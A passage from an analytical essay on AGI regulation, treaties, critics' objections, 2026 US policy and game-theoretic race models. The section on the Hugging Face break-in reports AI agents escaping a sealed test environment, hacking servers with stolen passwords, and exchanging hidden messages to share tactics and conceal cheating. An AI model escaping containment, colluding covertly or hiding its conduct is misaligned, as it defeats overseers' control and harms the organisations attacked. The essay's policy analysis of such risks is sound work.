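The board might call the project AGI research anyway, but it would then have no rule for choosing between supervision, a smaller budget and a ban. A supervisor would have no agreed warning signs to look for. If the board refused permission, the team could take its idea to a company outside the board's authority.

Under Wilson's treaty, the team would first ask whether its laboratory had to register. That depends on the threshold of danger, and if the threshold were defined by "AGI research", the team would face the same problem as the review board. If the team registered as a precaution, the experts would still need grounds for concern. Their data would be some game scores and theoretical arguments about what more capable successors might do. The AAAI panel had found such arguments unconvincing in 2009, so experts from mainstream AI would probably have seen no reason to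 act, though the members from civil society might have disagreed.

If the worried members won, they would have to tell every country what to restrict. An order against "AGI research" would let each government decide what counted, and a lenient government could allow the same project to continue. An order against all programs that learn from rewards would be clearer, but it would also stop harmless work on robots and industrial controllers. The team would have to rebut the concern without knowing what evidence would be enough. Redaction would also be awkward, because the dangerous detail in an AI paper may be the learning method itself, and removing it would leave little to publish. A biologist, by contrast, can remove a virus's genetic sequence from a paper and still report the findings.

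The lack of a definition is still a smaller problem for the treaty than for the review board. The board needs a definition for every proposal it reads, while the treaty's experts could begin with a crude threshold and revise it as they learned more. Legislatures often leave technical definitions to agencies for this reason. But in 2013 no group of experts had a workable definition.

### The case for starting early

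None of these proposals depended on AGI being close. The best argument for acting even if AGI is far off is that societies usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, as they did with cars and drugs, but nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. For this reason, Hughes wanted the regime in place before the threats emerged, and Wilson rejected trial and error.

Such a regime would also take a long time to build. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) found problems with every organisation they considered for producing the treaty. The United Nations General Assembly was the most common source of global treaties, but only member states and certain UN bodies could put an item on its agenda. The World Health Organization had produced just one treaty, on tobacco, and AI was outside its mandate. The Organisation for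 Economic Co-operation and Development had only 34 members. A new international body seemed perhaps the best option, and it could study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. Wilson and Baum also warned of "treaty fatigue", since some governments lacked the resources for more agreements and others didn't want to pay for them. If AGI arrived within a few years of the first convincing evidence, governments that waited for that evidence would probably be too late.

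This is a better argument for building institutions early than for writing detailed rules early. A register of projects and a staff of trained reviewers would be useful even if AGI differed from what anyone expected. People writing detailed rules have to guess what AGI will look like, and under rules based on Hughes's guess, inspectors would have watched computer networks instead of data centres.

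All four proposals explain why regulation is needed more thoroughly than they explain which rule would make an AGI safer. Wilson devotes about thirty pages to the dangers and the gaps in existing law, and about eleven to the treaty. Yampolskiy and Fox describe their boards in a single paragraph. The procedures can be checked, but their effectiveness would depend on what the experts later decided, and the supporters left that open. This matters less for a ban than for a permit, because experts who can recognise AGI research can stop it without knowing how to make an AGI safe. They would have to know which designs were safe to approve a project or supervise it usefully, and nobody knew that in 2013.

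## Why did critics expect regulation to fail or do harm?

Even if Wilson's experts had known which AGI designs were safe, regulators would still have had to find the people building unsafe ones. McGinnis (2010), a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in *Accelerating AI* that nobody could. He thought the fear of AGI was overblown but considered the danger real enough to justify public money. Like most critics of the time, he was mainly arguing against bans and heavy regulation, and several of the critics' arguments are much weaker against a milder rule.

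### Research in a garage

McGinnis argued that no treaty against AGI could be verified. He took Iran and North Korea as evidence that international institutions could not verify a ban even on nuclear weapons, although building them requires a large infrastructure and relatively few technologies. AGI could come from many different lines of research. Institutions no richer than colleges were already pursuing it, and he thought the work "can be done in a garage". He expected a country to struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, because the research was easy to do and its results would sell in far more industries than those of nuclear research.

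He also thought Joy's oath for scientists was useless. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they didn't believe Joy's forecasts, and many governments wouldn't let their scientists keep it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep it would often not know how, since nobody could predict which discoveries would lead to AGI.

Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, set out the difficulties more systematically. He called AI research discreet (it needs little visible equipment), diffuse (its contributors may live in different countries), discrete (contributors may build components separately without a common plan) and opaque (outsiders may be unable to work out how the product functions). The finished system may also do things its makers didn't foresee, which makes it hard for a court to decide who is responsible, and its makers may lose control of it.

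But Scherer still proposed regulating AI, through a scheme of certification backed by liability. According to the Alignment Forum's entry on regulation, he thought AI might still be open to regulation because governments and large corporations were becoming prominent in its development. A large corporation is easy for a regulator to find, and it has assets that a court can seize and employees who may report misconduct.

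Scherer has turned out to be right about the most capable models. The leading companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). That sum includes computers that serve customers as well as computers that train models, so it overstates the cost of any one project, but even a small part of this infrastructure would not fit in a garage. There are also few developers. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI develop the most capable models, and Nvidia makes the chips.

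McGinnis limited his claim about domestic bans to "current levels of technology", and it no longer holds for training frontier models. Data centres are so conspicuous that local people organise against them. New York's governor has issued a one-year moratorium on permits for them, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

It still holds for what people can do with a finished model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download, modify and run it. In July 2026 more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, asked the US government to preserve access to these open-weight models, partly because small businesses rely on cheap Chinese ones (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

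Older and cheaper models can be dangerous too. That same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. In *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (Satter, 2026), an engineer at a cybersecurity firm said his firm's agents already achieved similar results without needing the latest models.

A regulator can supervise the training of a frontier model, but it can't recall the copies once the developer has published the weights. If cheap models keep improving, individuals will eventually have abilities that only the largest companies have now. Rules on frontier training would then mainly delay this.

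### Military advantage and the worst states

McGinnis also doubted that states would want to enforce a ban, because they have always looked to new technology for an advantage in war. He pointed to the American fleet of Predator drones, which grew from 10 in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007. If only the United States gave up AI, he argued, rogue states would have more reason to develop it, and the world would lose the protection of the country he thought best able to keep the peace. He had already rejected a worldwide agreement, which would avoid this problem, as unverifiable.

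He was largely right about how governments behave. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after months of negotiations over whether the Pentagon could use its Claude model without the company's restrictions (Lau and Frame, *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In June a presidential memorandum directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI rapidly, according to the law firm Mintz's monthly report, *AI* (2026). In September Trump said of AI, "We can't stifle it, and we're leading by a lot," the Associated Press reported.

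It is less clear that restraint would empower the worst states. A country with a large lead can spend more time on safety without being overtaken than one that is barely ahead. Restraint would give a rogue state the lead only if that state were close behind, and few states can match hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

An AGI that its owner can't control is also a poor weapon. McGinnis gave this point little weight because he expected control to be manageable. He thought the main danger was an AI indifferent to human welfare, and that indifference was much easier to correct than malice. Someone who thinks indifference is as hard to correct as Yudkowsky did will worry less about which country builds AGI first.

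Governments also restrict technologies *because* they matter for security. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The administration did this even though it was determined to lead in AI and Anthropic was a leading American developer. It lifted the controls around the end of the month.

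### Paying for safe projects instead

McGinnis wanted the government to support safe AI rather than restrict AI in general. He admitted that officials didn't know enough to write requirements for a safe project, or even to define success clearly enough to offer a prize. He proposed research grants like those the US National Institutes of Health gives for medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that would both advance AI and include suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and expand if it worked. If the safe systems kept a head start in computing power, people could use them to guard against dangerous ones. McGinnis noted that the Singularity Institute seemed to want the government to stay out altogether.

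Kaushal and Nolan made a similar proposal in 2015, but their worry, according to the Alignment Forum's entry, was that a project willing to skirt the rules would be faster than projects that obeyed them. They suggested that the government fund AGI projects that met particular criteria, possibly as an "AI Manhattan Project". The funding would in effect compensate careful developers for the time they lost by following the rules.

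How much this matters depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. If a rule delays every lawful project by six months, a violator who was three months behind the leader will overtake it, but one who was two years behind will not. Secrecy also hinders violators because, as Hibbard had argued, a hidden project has trouble getting computers and experts.

So far, federal safety reviews in the United States have involved much shorter delays. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks at the administration's request while a government centre tested them. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House has since completed a voluntary review procedure with up to 30 days of access before release. Both postpone the release of a finished model, and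 the developer can work on the next one in the meantime. A company that refused would gain a few weeks of sales but hardly any time in developing AGI. Kaushal and Nolan's argument is much stronger against a rule that stops training.

Grants have a different weakness, because they influence only people who need the money. A modest programme might have shaped the field in 2010. By July 2026 federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, but even that is at most a few per cent of what the leading companies are spending. The mission doesn't test McGinnis's idea either, because it funds the use of AI for scientific research in fields such as biomedicine and quantum computing, not work to make AGI safe.

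A grant panel would also need to recognise safe projects, and it would know as little as a regulator about how to do that. Its mistakes would do less damage, because a good team that it rejected could carry on without the grant, but a dangerous team could do the same.

### A technology without a clear boundary

Goertzel and Joel Pitt, who were developing an open-source AGI project called OpenCog, thought governments were unlikely even to try a ban. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), they considered what would happen before and after an "AGI Sputnik", a technological achievement that makes it evident to the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI is possible in the short to medium term. The name refers to the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957.

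Banning AGI research before a Sputnik moment for AGI would require a legal line between AGI and narrow AI, and some critics didn't think anyone could draw one clearly enough. Parts of OpenCog, an AGI project, were also useful as narrow AI. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests for AGI, without a definitive result.

A vague ban would also threaten products people valued. Goertzel and Pitt couldn't imagine the US government forcing people back to the search engines of 1997, or Wall Street giving up its trading software while foreign competitors kept theirs. They struggled to find any advanced economy where speculative long-term risk had slowed a technology that was vaguely defined, obviously beneficial and useful in many industries. Nuclear power came closest, but it is easy to define and belongs to one sector, its economic benefits were relatively modest, and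 its risks were immediate.

Legislators have since found ways to avoid the problem, at least for rules milder than a ban. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would base its requirements on a developer's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The White House review covers models that reach a certain level of hacking ability on classified tests. Neither depends on a definition of general intelligence. Officials can apply these criteria, although they are crude and will sometimes put the threshold in the wrong place.

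Proposals for bans still define their target vaguely. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to prohibit superintelligence permanently. The summary that WLRN quotes defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. AI already exceeds human performance at many tasks, so a court would have to decide how many tasks are enough to count as superintelligence.

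### Lobbying and grudging compliance

Two objections in the 2013 survey apply to mild rules as well as bans. First, lobbying strongly affects legislation, and many interest groups would profit from speeding up AGI or holding it back. Second, developers who consider the rules a nuisance and fears about AGI overblown may obey only the letter of the law. Advocates of regulation might therefore have to persuade people working in the field as well as their governments.

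Lobbying can lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it should restrain. A captured regulator might relax the rules for everyone, or write rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Nvidia's effort to sell chips to China shows how industry can get a restriction relaxed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the US government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

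In a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models, companies warned that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers. The White House then exempted all open-weight models from its review, however capable, though the letter may not have caused the exemption. The review therefore omits the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

None of this makes having no regulation look better, because companies have at least as much influence when they write the rules themselves. In the September accord, the companies promised to have an outside auditor assess their safety controls, but NDTV Profit points out that the text doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A captured agency could hardly be more lenient. The more serious danger is a weak law that the public mistakes for a strong one, because it would reduce the pressure for a better one.

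Developers' attitudes have changed a great deal since 2013. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 people at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. But Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg have played down the danger of runaway AI, according to the Associated Press. A regulator would therefore find willing people in some companies and reluctant ones in others. Supporting regulation in general is also easier than obeying a particular rule that costs money.

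### The break-in at Hugging Face

Goertzel and Pitt thought the benefits of AGI would be too obvious for a ban to work once the Sputnik moment had come. Some countries might prohibit it, but others would press ahead, and the technology would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. Cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. Like Yudkowsky, they feared that a ban would leave AGI to rogue nations, and they thought a ban that countries systematically broke might be far riskier than no ban. They allowed one exception, in which technical obstacles delayed AGI long enough after the Sputnik moment for governments to set up a treaty system.

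The events of July 2026 partly test this prediction. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model in a sealed environment and intentionally left safeguards off. The models escaped and got into Hugging Face's servers by using previously unknown software flaws and stolen passwords.

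According to Lau and colleagues, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged hidden messages over seven days to share hacking tactics and conceal their cheating. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests.

The incident isn't exactly an AGI Sputnik, because it demonstrated the dangers of advanced AI more than its usefulness. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may fit better. But without a disaster, legislators are unlikely to get a much clearer warning than this incident. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called it a foreseeable failure of governance, since OpenAI alone had decided how to test the models and whether to turn the safeguards on. A federal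 law should also be quicker to pass than a treaty, because it doesn't need other countries' consent.

The table lists the main federal responses. The dates come mostly from Lau and colleagues and WLRN. The White House's first reaction comes from *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Federal response | Status in early December |
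|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing before release and voluntary incident reports | Not law |
| 23 July | The White House is monitoring the incident. House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep a means of shutting their systems down | Neither bill is law |
| August | The White House completes the review procedure that Trump had ordered on 2 June, before the incident, and keeps its contents secret | Voluntary |
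| 3 and 9 September | Members of Congress announce bills to ban superintelligence and to control AI agents | Not law |
| 14 September | Trump rejects the calls for a slowdown and describes the idea that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax" | No legal effect |
| 29 September | Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the accord on AI safety | Voluntary |
| November | After the midterm elections, House members form an AI safety caucus, and Representative Lori Trahan reworks the FRONTIER Act | Not law |

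By 4 December, 20 weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, none of these bills had become law. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas to enact, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. The federal government made some binding rules in this period. On 16 November, for example, the Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, but that rule doesn't regulate how American companies test their models.

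The states moved faster. Illinois enacted an AI safety law on 6 July, ten days before the break-in became public. In August Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under an existing law against deceptive trade practices. Laws like this can be useful after an incident, but they don't specify what precautions a developer should take before a test.

Goertzel and Pitt's prediction has held so far, though only partly for the reasons they gave. They expected competition between countries to prevent restrictions, and Trump does regard AI as critical to global competition. But ordinary politics also caused delay. The House had only one week in mid-September before breaking until after the elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, argued that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation. Twenty weeks is also a short time to pass a major law.

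Public pressure has had some effect. Two weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump signed an accord that allowed its steps to become law later. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, called this a change of posture, because administration officials had distrusted the groups best placed to conduct outside assessments.

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, or 290 and 67 if every member votes. A binding federal law will therefore need either Trump's acceptance or the support of many Republicans.

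## Does a race to build AGI strengthen the case for regulation?

Even a binding federal law would cover only developers in the United States, and opponents of regulation often argue that China would then take the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. Supporters of regulation think that rivals afraid of losing the race will neglect safety, and that only a common rule can hold all of them back at once. Both sides have a point, because a race makes an agreement more valuable and also harder to keep.

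### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put the problem into a simple mathematical model. Several teams are trying to build the first AGI, and only the winner's AGI matters because it will be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. It also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AGI is a success with probability s and a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff is:

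- 1 if it builds a successful AGI
- 1 − e if another team builds a successful AGI
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it

The number e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

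Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.5. The leader has a capability of 0.8, the follower has 0.6, and both know it. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is also 0.4. The follower can beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to cut. Any higher safety level for the leader would give the follower a reason to compete. At 0.5, for example, the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.3, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader therefore stays at 0.4 and wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

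Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to leave this equilibrium, and under their payoffs both would gain. If a rule forced both teams to choose complete safety, the leader would still win and nobody would cause a disaster. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But if only the leader obeyed the rule, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8, for a payoff of almost 0.8. Both teams therefore have good reason to want a rule, but the follower will obey it only if somebody can detect cheating in time and stop it.

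The next table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible capabilities when µ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas. The number of teams is n.

| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ ÷ (en) | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | c ÷ (en − e + 1) | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
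| Everyone's capability | Leader's lead ÷ e | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

For a given number of teams, less enmity reduces the risk in every row. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut their precautions in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

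In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak may take risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close may do the same. This could be a reason not to make developers publish what their systems can do, but *Racing to the Precipice* also notes that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that knowing capabilities can also reduce risk, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. In the two-team example, a lead of 0.5 instead of 0.2 would let the leader choose complete safety. Teams in the model also have no way to prove how careful they are, so it is of little use for judging rules that require developers to publish their safety tests.

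The model makes strong assumptions: there is only one prize, every team understands the risk its own choices create, and precautions always slow a team down. If µ is large enough, the teams choose complete safety on their own, so a rule would not make them any safer.

### Can states agree?

*Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) addresses the objection that regulation would fail because countries compete. People sometimes supported this objection by pointing to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but Shulman thought AI differed from nuclear weapons in important ways. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, he thought AGI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual.

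Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison with nuclear weapons. States can tolerate one more nuclear power, since deterrence has been stable and the existing powers protect their allies. An intelligence explosion, in which AIs design better AIs at increasing speed, might make deterrence much harder. A country a few months ahead could gain many generations of technology in that time, and might then be able to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely. Leads of that length are plausible, since the first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spied extensively on the American project and Britain had taken part in it.

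The second difference is that developing AGI could itself cause a global catastrophe, which would kill everyone, including the winners. The nuclear precedent offers little guidance here because, once physicists had dismissed the fear that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, American leaders did not have to decide whether to give up a decisive weapon to protect the world.

States would therefore gain more from an AI treaty than from a nuclear one, but Shulman and Armstrong also expected an AI treaty to be harder to achieve. Ordinary progress in AI brings large benefits that governments won't want to lose. Inspectors would have to watch researchers and computers throughout each country, because AI work doesn't need rare materials. Punishment might also come too late, since a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to ignore sanctions. And in a race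 without a treaty, the countries that worry least about the risk are the most likely to take the lead.

They hoped that early AI systems might help with enforcement. Shulman suggested AI inspectors that could examine everything but report only violations, so that a country could admit them without exposing its secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors, which is difficult if the treaty exists because nobody knows how to make AI trustworthy.

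*Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) gave reasons to expect less cooperation. Gubrud, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy credit with introducing the term AGI, expected advanced AI and molecular manufacturing, which builds products atom by atom, to let countries make what they needed from local materials. World trade would then decline, and with it one of the main interests countries share in keeping the peace.

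Gubrud also feared that the new technologies would undo the nuclear stalemate. Automated factories could expand an arsenal very quickly, so two roughly equal rivals would each feel pressure to start rearming before the other. Once rearmed, their forces would be in close contact at sea and in space, where whoever struck first would have an advantage. He thought this made international control more necessary. He wanted arms control with verification, and ultimately an integrated security system for the whole world.

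Unlike Shulman and Armstrong, Gubrud thought it unlikely that any country would gain a decisive lead. He expected several industrial powers to develop the technology at about the same time, partly because developing it even a few years earlier would be very expensive. If he was right, winning the race is worth less than its supporters believe, but a confrontation between equals would also be dangerous.

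The economist James Miller took the opposite view of the prize in his book *Singularity Rising* (2012), which he quoted in a comment on *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. He argued that the first country with an obedient "ultra-AI" would control everything and could shut down its rivals' projects. Rival governments might be unable to cooperate even if they understood that haste could destroy the world. Miller compared their position to the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but mutual betrayal leaves both worse off than cooperation.

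According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Miller also thought that a country losing the race might launch a nuclear attack to stop the winner, even if retaliation would kill most of its own people. He expected most countries to break a treaty because they could easily run a secret programme. These two arguments are in some tension, because a government can attack a rival for being ahead only if it believes the rival is ahead. The danger of a first strike is also an argument against racing openly, since pulling ahead makes a country a target.

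Shulman and Miller both assume that the first AGI could be decisive. They disagree mainly about whether fear of losing the race, or of an accident, would be enough to overcome the difficulty of checking what a rival is doing. Data centres have made part of that checking easier than either expected.

### Races between companies

Miller pointed out that companies can have an arms race too, and two economic models from 2026 examine such a race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, when more firms compete, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does.

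Each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Past that level, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out will suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why heads of AI companies call for regulation while spending heavily on the race, even if they are neither selfless nor lying.

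The critical number also matters for policy. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but below the critical number it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the firms can do more safety work. Restricting their computing power could then do harm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find some merit in reducing the number of firms and supporting those that remain, or in a cautious public project. To use these results, a regulator would need to know which side of the critical number the industry is on.

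*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems. At full speed, the labs put half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety, and finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the same research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to about 6%.

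The large difference comes from which losses each lab counts. Gan measures danger as a hazard that accumulates over time, and a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. Labs acting together would accept another month's delay if it reduced the total by 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate. A lab acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, so the delay would have to reduce the total by three times as much, or 0.0075. The delay would also lower the lab's chance of winning the market, which adds 0.075 to the required reduction. Altogether, a month's delay would have to reduce the hazard by about 0.083, or 33 times as much as under the common rule.

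These figures rest on assumptions, not measurements of real labs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research, then set the strength of the competition to produce that result. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule still reduces it to about 4%, a much smaller drop in percentage points. If safety researchers learned nothing during the extra months, slowing down would only prolong the danger.

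In this model, a safety rule reduces risk less if it doesn't also limit speed. If every lab had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety share, a common limit on research would reduce it to about 4%. Publishing every discovery about capabilities immediately would also slow the labs, because none of them could get ahead. Disclosure in *Racing to the Precipice* is different because teams learn how capable their rivals are but can't copy them. However, foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, would also get the published discoveries.

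### Would regulation hand the lead to China?

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* disputes the game theory behind the popular argument that "if we don't build it, they will". Whether a country should race depends on the payoffs, including how bad it would be for its rival to win. Suppose that China racing alone would have a 30% chance of causing an extinction-level catastrophe, and that an American effort to catch up would raise this to 60% and give each country an equal chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the payoff is 1 for winning safely, 0 for a catastrophe, and 1 minus "enmity" if the rival wins safely. If the United States thinks a safe Chinese AGI would be as bad as extinction (an enmity of 1), it gets nothing by staying out and 0.2 by racing (half of 40%), so it should race. If it thinks a safe Chinese AGI would be bad but tolerable (say, an enmity of 0.5), it gets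 0.35 by staying out (70% × 0.5) and only 0.3 by racing, so it should stay out.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result by treating catastrophe as a loss that both countries share. The loss then cancels out when each country compares moving first with moving second, so fear of being second determines its choice. That is reasonable if the risk is the same whatever either country does, but the loss no longer cancels out if a country can lower the risk by being more careful.

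The earlier two-team example can also show what happens when only the leader's country regulates. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the results follow from their payoffs. The leader's capability is still 0.8, the follower's 0.6 and enmity 0.5.

| Minimum safety level for the leader | Winner | Winner's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or up to 0.4 | Leader | 0.4 | 60% |
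| 0.5 | Follower | Just under 0.3 | About 70% |
| 0.6 | Follower | Just under 0.4 | About 60% |
| 0.8 | Follower | Just under 0.6 | About 40% |
| 1 | Follower | Just under 0.8 | About 20% |

A rule slightly stricter than the leader's own choice is the worst of these. It gives the follower the lead, and the follower still has to take large risks to keep it. Under a much stricter rule, the leader also loses its lead, but the follower can then win without hurrying. If the rule requires complete safety, the leader's payoff is about 0.4, the same as in the unregulated race, although with an enmity of 1 the leader would get nothing.

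This result can fail if a third team is also racing. If that team has a capability of 0.55, the follower leads it by only 0.05 and can keep that lead only with a safety level of 0.1 or less. A strict rule for the leader alone would then raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 90%. A country that regulates alone therefore needs to know how far behind its rivals are and whether they are also racing each other.

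Other models differ on how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, if one of the three labs cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce their share only from 50% to 35%. The overall risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement expected from the common rule. With a smaller prize, rivals might speed up in response to a modest cut. These are models of companies, and a government that sees AGI as a weapon may behave differently.

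The length of the lead also matters. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A rule that delayed the leader by a few weeks would then hardly affect which country is ahead. A year's delay could also reduce the risk, depending on how the labs used it. In Gan's model of the three labs, slowing research enough to delay the finish by a year, while keeping safety at 5% of computing power, reduces the risk from 75% to 47%. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a lab instead begins with safety research alone and then follows the full-speed schedule, reaching every milestone late. Because its stock of chips has grown, it can keep to that schedule with a smaller share of them and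 use the rest for safety. The risk can then fall to 8%, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the main scenario. That plan takes computing power away from customers and uses up the whole lead.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that powerful countries should not race to build AGI. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers, and they argue that racing raises the risk of nuclear instability and makes technical safety research less likely to succeed. They prefer cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence. If they are right about domination, enmity is effectively lower than governments assume, and each country has less to lose by being careful. But a government that disagrees will still race, and its rivals have to plan for that.

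Several of the leading AGI developers are American, so the United States has a race at home as well as one with China. A single US law can bind all of these companies, unlike a voluntary promise by one company or a treaty that China refuses to sign. Such a law could remove much of the pressure the companies put on one another without handing China the lead, as long as the delay it causes is shorter than that lead. A longer delay would require China to slow down as well, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement between the two countries.

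## What does the record of other dangerous technologies show?

The United States and China have no treaty on AI, but rival governments have restrained dangerous technologies before. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited this record in support of regulation, writing that many technologies had been "successfully subjected to international regulation". They gave no examples in that passage, and shortly before it they had named nuclear disarmament and climate change as areas where global cooperation had been very difficult.

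### Nuclear weapons

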